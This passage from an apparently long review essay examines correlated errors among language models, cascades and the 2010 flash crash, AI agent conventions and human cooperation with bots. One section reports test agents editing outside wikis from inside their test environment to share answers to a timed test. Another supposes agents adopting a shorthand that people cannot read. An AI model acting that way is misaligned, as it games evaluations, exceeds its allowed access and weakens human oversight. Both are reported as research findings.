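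*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies the formula to language models that vote on an answer. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority in a large enough group is almost certain to be right, but correlation removes this guarantee. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that when each agent is right with probability p and the correlation between agents is ρ, the variance of the share of correct agents never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, that share typically varies by about 14 percentage points from one question to the next, even among a million agents, so the majority will sometimes be wrong.

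### How alike language models err

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. But more accurate models also err less often, so joint failures can become rarer even as the remaining errors become more similar.

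Random choice is a weak baseline because people also favor some wrong answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) therefore compares models with humans. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of statements relate, for example whether one follows from the other. On the main set of 1,000 items, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Across three datasets, the models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, and human annotators to 4.0 to 5.8. However, Kohli counted any answer that differed from the majority of 100 annotators as an error, and a third of the items were ones on which people disagreed most, so some of these errors are matters of opinion.

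The gap is wider in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three leading models' errors on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while people's errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with 1.9 to 2.5 for three people.

Taking a majority vote among several models therefore helps less than one might expect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

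Similar errors do the most harm to people who need only one of many decisions to go their way. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The models agree partly because some applicants really do fit the job better, but an applicant whom they misjudge has few other places to try.

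Agents that work for different principals should differ more in their actions than in their answers to test questions, because they have different instructions, budgets and private information. There is little evidence from real markets. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a finding that orders for shares in hard-to-analyse firms became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. This would happen if traders relied on the same models, but it could have other causes.

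The supply of models is also concentrated. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Suppose that each supplier offers one model, that agents on the same model always err together, and that the errors of agents on different models have Kohli's correlation of 0.39. With these market shares, any large number of agents is equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. Replacing the current suppliers with 20 of equal size would raise this only to 2.4. Keeping the current suppliers but lowering the correlation between their models' errors to 0.1 would raise it to 2.8. Doing both would raise it to 6.9, so new suppliers help much more if their models' errors are less correlated.

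### How failures travel along links

In *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002), the sociologist Duncan Watts described how failures can spread through a network in which each member fails once a certain share of its partners has failed. If that share is one fifth, a firm with four partners fails as soon as one of them does, but a firm with ten partners fails only when a second one does.

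A single failure can therefore start a large cascade only by spreading through members with five partners or fewer. Watts's condition implies that this can happen in a large random network if members have between about 1 and 5.8 partners on average. Below that range the network is split into fragments that a failure cannot leave, and above it most members have too many partners to fail when one partner does. Just below the upper limit, almost every failure stays small, but the rare one that spreads widely brings down nearly the whole network.

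When agents make the same errors, having many partners may no longer protect them. In a large random network where each member has ten partners and fails once two of them have failed, a single failure doesn't spread. If a shared fault disables a random 0.5% of members at once, the damage grows only to about 0.7%. But if the fault disables 1%, enough members have two failed partners to keep the cascade growing until the entire network fails.

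Members of Watts's network either fail or stay intact, whereas financial losses can be divided. In Moran and Bouchaud's avalanches among firms, having more suppliers gave a firm more ways to fail, but spreading a loss among more creditors can reduce each one's share. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi proved that dense lending links between banks make the system more stable when shocks are small and less stable when they are large.

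In a simplified example, ten banks can each absorb a loss of 1, and each passes any further loss in equal parts to the banks that lent to it. One bank then suffers a loss of 5.5 in one case and 20 in another.

| Links between the ten banks | Failures after a loss of 5.5 | Failures after a loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A ring, where each bank passes losses to the next | 5 | 10 |
| Every bank linked to every other | 1 | 10 |
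| Two separate groups of five, fully linked inside | 5 | 5 |

Together the ten banks can absorb a loss of 10. Full links divide a smaller loss into harmless portions but cause every bank to fail when the loss is larger. Separation limits the failures from the loss of 20 to five banks, but outsiders bear more of the loss. The five failed banks absorb only 5, so their depositors and other outside creditors bear 15, compared with 10 under full links.

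*Systemic Risk in Banking Ecosystems* (2011), by Andrew Haldane and Robert May, connects similarity with contagion. It argues that before the 2008 crisis, banks became more alike as they diversified to reduce their own risk. Suppose two investments each lose as many millions as the roll of a separate die, and a bank fails if it loses five million or more. If each of two banks holds one investment, each fails with probability 1/3, and both fail with probability 1/9. If each holds half of both, each fails only when the dice add up to ten or more, which has a probability of 1/6. Each bank is safer, but because they now always fail together, the probability that both fail rises from 1/9 to 1/6.

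Haldane and May also distinguish two ways for trouble to spread. Losses on loans tend to shrink as they pass from bank to bank, because each lender absorbs part of them. But when failing banks sell their assets in a hurry, prices fall for everyone who holds the same assets, which can ruin banks that have no direct link to the sellers. This damage grows with every failure.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

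In the flash crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour because many trading programs reacted alike in closely linked markets. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* reconstructs the crash. The US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, published it jointly that September.

Prices had been falling all day because of worries about European government debt, and many buyers had already withdrawn. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company set the program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. An earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours, but this one took about 20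 minutes.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long, bought many of the first contracts. At about 2:41 they began to sell them, often to one another. This raised trading volume without bringing in lasting buyers, and the fund's program, which set its pace by volume, sold faster. The price fell about 3% in four minutes. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Orders to buy had shrunk to $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

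At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The pause ended the fall in the E-mini, but the crisis in individual shares was just beginning. Firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had set safety limits in their trading programs, and the sudden fall triggered many of these at once. Some firms stopped trading, and others offered only very low prices. Sell orders then met placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled these trades.

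### What carries over to AI agents

The fund's program followed its instructions and the safety limits protected the firms that had set them, so none of this required a malfunction. AI agents could produce the same kind of feedback if principals tie their agents' actions to a signal that the agents affect, for instance by telling purchasing agents to order more whenever demand looks strong. The crash in individual shares also shows that letting each firm stop its own agents does not make the whole system safe, because if every firm withdraws its agents at the first sign of trouble, the withdrawal can itself be a shock.

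The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed strategies. An agent that runs on a language model could recognise that one cent makes no sense as the price of a large company's share, and refuse to sell. But agents that share a model may all refuse at once, or all miss the same warning.

Some conditions that limited the damage in the 2010 flash crash are missing for most AI agents. One exchange handled all E-mini trading and could halt it, while agents that order goods, send messages and change software across the open internet have no common venue that could halt them. Exchanges could cancel trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can undo a message people have already read or a delivery that came too late. Even with the exchanges' detailed records of orders and trades, regulators took almost five months to explain a half-hour crisis.

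### What financial authorities expect

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that firms relying on similar models could take similar positions and act alike under stress. The *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) shows that the committee expected such risks to grow, possibly rapidly, and asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the bank was already testing for herding and rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened.

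In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for low-risk tasks such as research (Breeden, 2026). She added that this could change quickly, and that it is unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports the results of a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

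Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, also warned that firms with similar models could react the same way, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Jonathan Hall, a Bank of England committee member, said the dangers of trading agents include collusion, volatility and a loss of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

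EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports a warning from Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, that agents could move deposits faster than banks can respond. Even without agents, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023. If agents watch bank news around the clock for depositors, each withdrawal may be sensible on its own, but together they could destroy a sound bank.

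In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the regulators of large economies, examined firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers. It has since drawn up 12 practices for responsible adoption. Warnings about AI agents in markets rest mainly on reasoning, older crises and simulations, because agents have not yet caused a market crash that researchers could study. In a project with the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England is now simulating markets with AI portfolio managers to learn which features of agents produce herding.

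### Remedies and the evidence for them

A regulator could encourage firms to use different models. The best evidence for this remedy is indirect. In a traffic experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, for example, people's differing habits kept them from crowding as the agents did. Superficial variety may achieve little, since Kohli found that changing the wording of the task or the randomness of the answers hardly raised the effective number of judges. In Watts's model, greater variation in how many failures members can tolerate even makes large cascades easier to start, because failures can begin with the most fragile members. Incentives are also a problem, since a firm that gives up the best model bears the whole loss in quality but shares the gain in stability with everyone.

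The evidence for circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a sharp price move, is more direct. The E-mini began to recover right after the five-second pause, although one event is not enough to show that the pause caused the recovery. After the crash, US regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any large company's share that moved 10% within five minutes (Misunderstood Finance, 2010). An official advisory committee judged that the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

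A badly chosen trigger can make matters worse. In January 2016 China began to pause share trading when the main index had fallen 5% and to close the market for the day at 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the authorities suspended the rule. One explanation is that traders rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them. Breeden suggests studying similar safeguards or kill switches for faulty AI models. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called for a kill switch in September 2026. Triggers are harder to choose outside markets because few activities have a single number, like a price, that shows at once when something is wrong.

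Separating systems limits how far a failure can spread. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Computers with other operating systems kept running, so an organisation with a backup on one of them could continue to work. Breeden asks whether key financial firms should have completely separate backup systems, and whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services, as Ukrainian banks arranged to do in 2022. Some researchers propose partly separated markets for agents for similar reasons. But separation also prevents firms from sharing small losses, as the example of the ten banks shows.

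Spare capacity lets a system absorb larger shocks without cutting links or replacing models. The evidence from banking is mixed. *Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter and colleagues, 2021) studied 17 countries over about 150 years and found that larger capital buffers did not make financial crises less likely, but economies with better-capitalised banks recovered faster. For an organisation that relies on AI agents, spare capacity includes people who can still do the work themselves. They are expensive to keep and easy to cut when nothing has failed for years, and a firm that introduced agents to save on staff has little reason of its own to keep them.

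## How populations of AI agents form and change conventions

The similarity between AI agents can make them crowd onto one road or server, but it should help them when the best choice is whatever everyone else chooses. A large population of agents needs conventions for many choices of this kind, including how to format an offer and which message closes a deal, and no authority will write them all. In experiments, groups of AI agents have developed conventions by themselves, but which convention they settle on often depends on quirks of the underlying model or on who acted first.

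### The naming game

In the naming game, members of a group repeatedly meet in random pairs, and each proposes a name for the same thing. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Nobody sees the whole group or earns extra when everyone agrees. Even so, groups of people who play the game in a laboratory end up using a single name.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play the naming game. Each group had 24 agents running on the same model, and the names were ten letters of the alphabet. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. They remembered only their last five meetings, and their instructions described a game between two players without mentioning a group. Two agents choosing at random would match one time in ten. Groups on three of the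 four models settled on one letter by about round 15, where a round was long enough for every agent to play at least once on average. Groups on the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, in a similar number of rounds.

Conventions form largely because agents remember several past meetings. In a version with two letters, agents with only one past meeting nearly always copied their partner, keeping their letter after a match and switching after a mismatch. Copying alone does not produce agreement, because two mismatched agents trade letters. But if agents follow the majority of their last five meetings, the more common letter can spread. When 60% of the group uses Q, an agent has a 68% chance of having met Q at least three times in five meetings, so the share using Q rises from 60% towards 68%, and then further.

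### Preferences that appear only in groups

Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even though all ten were equally good. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in the version with two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 trials, an agent on Llama 3.1 with no memory chose Q 49.2% of the time and M 50.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. Yet groups of such agents tended to settle on M.

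The bias comes from how the agents respond to failure. An agent that failed by playing M against Q, and then failed again by playing Q against M, went back to M 85% of the time. When the letters were swapped, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. Testing an agent with an empty memory cannot reveal this difference, which is why Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that developers should also test alignment in groups.

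In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeated the game with pairs of socially loaded words. They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, which let them simulate very large groups with little computation. Interaction could strengthen or reverse an individual preference, or create one. For example, single agents on Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Single agents on all four models behaved almost identically with the pair "her" and "his", but groups on two models settled on "her" and groups on the other two settled on "his".

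Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that such a regularity no longer counts as a norm, because repeated runs under the same conditions can't end differently. The objection has some force, since a convention is supposed to be arbitrary and here the model in effect determines the outcome. But the predictability is useful in practice, because a developer could simulate a large population before releasing it and find out what it will settle on.

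### How many agents it takes to change a convention

Once a group had settled on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents that always played the other letter. The critical mass, the smallest share of committed agents that made the whole group switch, ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. The 2% was a single agent in a group of 48 on Llama 3. Groups on Llama 2 switched only when two-thirds of the agents, a majority, were committed. Groups on Llama 3.1 gave up the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

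In the driving game, a driver had reason to switch sides only when more than half of the others had done so. A much smaller minority can win here, partly because agents have short memories. Suppose that 25% of a large population always uses a new name and everyone else follows the majority of their last five meetings. By chance, about 10% of the others will have met the new name at least three times. They adopt it, which raises its share to about 33%, so more agents meet it often enough to adopt it, and eventually all of them do. In this simple model, the critical mass is about 17%. If agents remember their last 25 meetings, a minority name is less likely to appear in most of them by chance, and the critical mass rises to about 31%. With very long memories, it approaches one half. Operators decide how much their agents remember, so they influence how easily outsiders can overturn a convention.

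Damon Centola and colleagues ran a similar experiment with people in 2018 and found a critical mass of about 25%. Flint Ashery and colleagues also cite figures from outside the laboratory, which vary almost as widely as their own results. Some studies propose 30 to 40% for conventions about gender in corporate leadership, while others report that 0.3% of a population set off changes in language.

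A newer study, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), ran the naming game on more models, 12 in all, but only ones small enough to fit on a single consumer graphics card. Conventions formed with ten of them. A committed minority of 20% was enough to change the convention with two models, while five needed 30% or more, and with two others even 40% was not enough. None of the estimates matched the human range, which Bin Tareaf puts at 21 to 25%. The estimates are rough, however, because the study tested only a few minority sizes. There is no sign that AI agents in general have one critical mass.

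### Did the agents already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents' conventions were spontaneous. Among other objections, they report that after a match the experiment's software cuts an agent's list of names down to the one that matched, which makes further matches more likely whatever the model does.

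Their main objection is that the models were trained on research about such games and may simply be reproducing its results, a problem known as data leakage. They showed 14 models the rules and asked what the rules brought to mind. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that the best strategy is to repeat a successful move. Fewer predicted the outcome for the whole group.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that cutting down the list is a standard part of the naming game and does not make group-wide agreement trivial, because different pairs first agree on different names. When asked how many opponents they faced, all the models answered as if there were only one. A player that acted on this assumption and always kept the first name that worked would prevent the group from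 agreeing. They add that agents following a memorised script would not have given in to committed minorities.

The reply is convincing about which letter wins, since textbooks give no reason to prefer M to Q. It is less convincing about minorities, because an agent that had only learned to switch after failures would also give in to a persistent minority. Bin Tareaf's results lend some support to both sides. When all agents saw the ten names in the same order, five models matched in all of the first 20 meetings, always on the first name in the list. When each agent saw its own shuffled list, these models needed 75 to 129 meetings but still ended on a shared name. A common preference for certain names therefore explains much of the agreement, but the agents also adjusted to one another. The order of the list can't explain the result of the original experiment, which shuffled it from the start.

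The dispute matters most to researchers who want to use AI agents as stand-ins for people. Agents at work in an economy will have been trained on the same textbooks as agents in a laboratory, so their conventions will be real wherever the behaviour comes from. But if the behaviour depends on recognising a familiar game, it may not carry over to situations that don't resemble one. People have the same problem to some extent. Barrie and Törnberg point to evidence that economics students reach textbook outcomes more often than other people do.

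### When agents can see what everyone chose

In the naming game, an agent learns about the group only through its partners, whereas many websites show everyone's choices at once, as votes or ratings. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied this second case with ten models in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, a 2025 preprint of a paper published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Half of the agents in a group started with one meaningless option and half with another. Then one agent at a time, picked at random, saw a list of all the others' current choices and chose again. The agents had no memory and received no reward for agreeing.

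Let m be the group's current lean, the share of agents with the first option minus the share with the second. A split of 60 to 40 gives m = 0.2. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high values it always sides with the majority.

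If every agent chooses by this rule, the next lean is tanh(βm) on average. A group that starts with a lean settles on a lasting majority if β is above 1 and returns to an even split if β is below 1. Starting from m = 0.2, a group with β = 1.5 moves to 0.29, then 0.41, and levels off at 0.86, with 93% of the agents on one side. A group with β = 0.8 moves to 0.16, then 0.13, and gradually returns to an even split.

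Full agreement requires a stronger majority force, β. Even when all the others agree, an agent still picks the opposite option with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents contains about N × e^(−2β) dissenters on average. That average is below one only if β exceeds ½ ln N, which is 1.7 for 30 agents and about 3.5 for 1,000. Larger groups need a higher β, but in most models β fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that agreement fails above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested.

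These models date from 2024, and newer ones seem less limited. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, the source of one of the traffic simulations, repeated the measurement in July 2026 with six models. It found no maximum group size for Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, which followed even a slight majority in a long list. It also found no limit for a DeepSeek model whose β stayed near 1.9, because it counts agreement as failing only when β drops below 1. Under the stricter condition that β exceed ½ ln N, a group using that model would stop reaching full agreement at about 45 agents. In a group of 1,000, about 27 would dissent at any time, which is close enough to agreement for most purposes.

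When the same study gave GPT-4o the totals for each option along with the list, β no longer fell as the group grew. GPT-4o could also identify the more common option in a long list when it had no other task. The limit therefore seems to arise when a model has to read a long list and make its own choice at the same time. A website that displays vote totals might remove this limit.

De Marzo and colleagues tested only arbitrary choices with no stakes, and their agents had no memory or private information. A real agent usually has a principal who prefers one outcome, and it may lose money by following a mistaken majority. According to Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, De Marzo says the results show a basic ingredient of cooperation, but not that agents can already handle complex tasks together.

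### How groups get stuck

Most choices outside the laboratory aren't neutral. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, therefore gave nine models 100 pairs of opposing opinions on subjects such as energy and social justice. They added a term h to the rule for the agents' own preference, so that the probability becomes

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

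With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent facing an evenly divided group picks the first option 69% of the time. But if 95% of the group starts with the second option, about 94% still hold it once the group settles, because the majority's influence outweighs the agents' preference for the first option. With h = 0.3, an agent facing an even split picks the first option 77% of the time, and a group that starts with 95% on the second option gradually switches to the first.

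For more than 60% of the opinion pairs, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, was in the range where a group can get stuck. The figures were 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a ChatGPT model. In one run, 35 committed agents that favoured classifying people by biological sex joined 50 Gemma agents that favoured classifying them by self-identified gender. The group switched to the committed agents' opinion and did not switch back after they left. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the group returned to its first opinion even after 225 committed agents had joined and left.

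De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it holds the opinion its members would not reach from an even start. That opinion may be right or wrong, and it could be one that the group's developers prefer. It matters for stability that the effect of the pressure lasts after the pressure ends, even though no agent remembers it, so an investigator who examined the agents one by one afterwards would find nothing wrong with them.

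### Conventions in the open

The clearest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from an accident in May and June 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis from inside their test environment. They used the wikis to pass each other questions and answers from a timed test, though nobody had asked them to cooperate. Each agent lasted an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analysed 5,929 edits made under 1,201 usernames. The number of usernames is only a rough guide to the number of agents, because an agent could change its name.

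The agents copied whatever they could see, roughly in proportion to how common it was. If two in ten of the latest usernames contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers put it in theirs. Some agents called the fourth round of the test "R4" and others "#4", and newcomers mostly used the form already on the page. When the page and the wiki's latest edits differed, 72% followed the page. As a result, each page was fairly consistent but differed from other pages.

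Copying was weaker where the model had a habit of its own, such as using capital letters. An agent that saw only "#4" wrote "R4" 5% of the time, whereas one that saw only "confirmed" wrote it in capitals 14% of the time. De Marzo and colleagues infer that newly coined terms and procedures are the easiest to plant, and that whoever writes first can steer later agents without any access to the models. Their fitted copying rates imply that if each generation of agents saw only the previous generation's text, an initial imbalance would halve in about seven generations for terms coined on the wiki and in about two for habits such as capital letters. On a real page the first text stays visible, which should make its influence last longer. The logs record what was on the page but not what the agents read, so the evidence for copying is statistical.

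Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted about 185,000 active agents there and found many of the statistical patterns seen in human forums. The agents drew worldwide attention when they seemed to start a religion and invent a private language.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, concludes that people were responsible for most of this activity. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting the agent. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral episodes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but only about 17,000 human accounts operated them.

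Timing is an imperfect test of whether a person is directing an agent. An agent may post irregularly for technical reasons, and one that posts at regular intervals may be following a person's detailed instructions. Users interviewed for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) mostly steered their agents by giving them material, direction and limits, and seldom directed individual posts. Every agent also follows instruction files from the site itself (*Form Without Function*, 2026). If thousands of agents start to behave alike, they may have influenced one another or all read the same file. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that agents form conventions without human direction.

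The nonprofit Sage started AI Village in April 2025 with four agents that each had a computer and shared a group chat. Their first task was to raise money for charity. People set the goals, and at first viewers could also write in the chat. The project shows in detail how a few agents divide work and interfere with each other, but it is too small and too closely guided to show how a population settles on a convention.

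### Does quick agreement stabilise a society?

Quick agreement is clearly useful when any shared choice will do. Agents that copy what they see will adopt human conventions wherever people are in the majority, and will soon return to them after a disturbance. Such conventions need no enforcement, unlike rules that members gain by breaking.

Bad conventions are protected in the same way. Suppose agents use an old message format that earns each of them 1 per successful deal, and a new format would earn 2. If a share p of the agents uses the new format, it earns 2p on average and the old one earns 1 − p, so an agent gains by switching only once more than a third have switched. Agents that follow the majority wait until half have. A shorthand that people can't read could persist in this way even if every principal would prefer plain language. Deals would continue as usual, but people would gradually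 lose the ability to check what their agents were agreeing to.

A committed minority can break such a deadlock, but it can equally well replace a good convention with a bad one. For committed members to make up 25% of a group with 1,000 ordinary members, an organiser has to add 333 of them. Persuading 333 people takes a campaign, but one operator can start 333 copies of an agent and may be able to withdraw them later without the group switching back. People in a mixed population could slow this down, because they remember how things were done before and are less inclined to adopt wording that they think came from an AI (*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, 2026).

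Agents can therefore make conventions too fragile or too durable, and the same model may do both, depending on the choice. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents dropped one letter unprompted and held on to the other. Developers who start every test with a blank memory will miss this. To catch it, they would have to start groups from each possible convention, add committed agents, remove them, and see whether the group recovers. A quicker method is available where agents can see everyone's choices. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues measured how an agent responds to groups divided in different proportions, and could then predict fairly well which groups would get stuck.

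## How AI agents affect cooperation and opinion among people

People may behave differently once they know that some members of their group are software. If they contribute less to shared goods as a result, AI agents could weaken cooperation even without cheating anyone. Most experiments on this question use bots, which are simple programs that follow a script.

### Do people cooperate less with machines?

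Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, had 236 people play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three people and one bot. Each player received 100 tokens a round and chose how many to put in a common pot, which grew by half and was then split equally. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. Under either label, the bot gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's previous average.

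People gave 40 to 50 tokens at first and 30 to 40 by the end under either label. Mutzner and colleagues had predicted lower contributions with an AI, but average contributions under the two labels differed by 0.4 tokens. A statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens. However, they added the test after registering their plan, and their analysis doesn't allow for group members influencing one another, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. About 19% of participants doubted what they had been told about their group, but leaving them out did not change the main result.

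The label may have mattered little because players saw only the group's total. If the total was low, nobody could tell whether the AI or a person had given little. The bot's contribution was also only one part of the average to which people responded. By the study's estimate, people gave about 0.14 tokens more for each extra token that the others had given on average in the previous round. A bot that gives 100 tokens instead of none raises that average by 33, so each person would give only about 5 more. Groups with a generous bot did not give significantly more than groups with a free-riding one.

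Many earlier experiments found that people cooperate less with partners they believe to be machines, an effect called the machine penalty. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, measured it with nearly 2,000 people in groups of four, who played 20 rounds with 20 tokens each. All the players were people, but some were told that their three partners were machines, so any difference came from that belief. Those players gave 2.4 to 4.0 fewer tokens, or 12 to 20% of what they had, than players who knew their partners were human.

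These players also saw only the group's total, so anonymity alone can't explain why Mutzner and colleagues found no penalty. A likelier reason is that each person in their experiment had two human partners. When Makovi and colleagues told players that only one or two of their partners were machines, contributions were also as high as in all-human groups. People may keep contributing as long as holding back would hurt another person, though neither experiment tested this.

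In an experiment with 1,198 people, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*) found that participants returned a machine's favours much more readily when they knew that a human would receive its earnings. People might therefore treat an AI agent more fairly if it makes clear whose money is at stake.

Makovi and colleagues also tested remedies. Showing what each player had given did not remove the gap. Letting players pay only to reward one another, or only to fine one another, raised contributions but left the gap in place. The gap disappeared only when both options were available, even though players used fewer than one in twenty of their chances to fine someone. After seeing the data, Makovi and colleagues suggested that people who had earned rewards from supposed machines tried giving less, and that the possibility of a fine discouraged this.

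How an agent behaves also affects whether people cooperate with it. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people met a new partner in each of ten rounds, knew whether it was a human or a machine, and exchanged messages with it before choosing whether to cooperate. They cooperated as much with language-model agents that acted fairly as with other people, but less with agents that were selfish or always cooperated.

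### Random bots and automatic steering

Software can also change how people deal with one another. In Shirado and Christakis (2017), *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, 4,000 people played a colouring game in 230 networks of 20 places each. Players in each network worked together to choose colours so that no two neighbours matched, but each saw only their own neighbours. In most of the networks, bots took three of the 20 places. Bots that sometimes chose colours at random cut the median time to a solution by 55.6% when placed in central positions.

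A row of four players coloured red, blue, blue and red shows why randomness helps. The two in the middle clash because they match, but if either switches, they clash with their other neighbour instead, so nobody gains by changing alone. If the first player switches to blue at random, the second has two clashes and turns red. The row becomes blue, red, blue, red, which solves the puzzle. As in the learning models, a little exploration can free a group from a poor equilibrium. Here the bots made the random moves and took on the extra clashes these caused.

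*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) tested bots in a public goods game with 1,024 people in 64 networks. The bots used only local information to intervene in people's choice of partners. Cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% during the game, whereas it usually declines in human-only groups.

Driving automation had a less welcome effect. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 150 pairs of people steered small robotic cars over the internet, driving towards each other on a single-lane road. Faster drivers earned more, up to $1.50 a round. A driver who left the road to let the other pass slowed down by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds, so they could take turns giving way.

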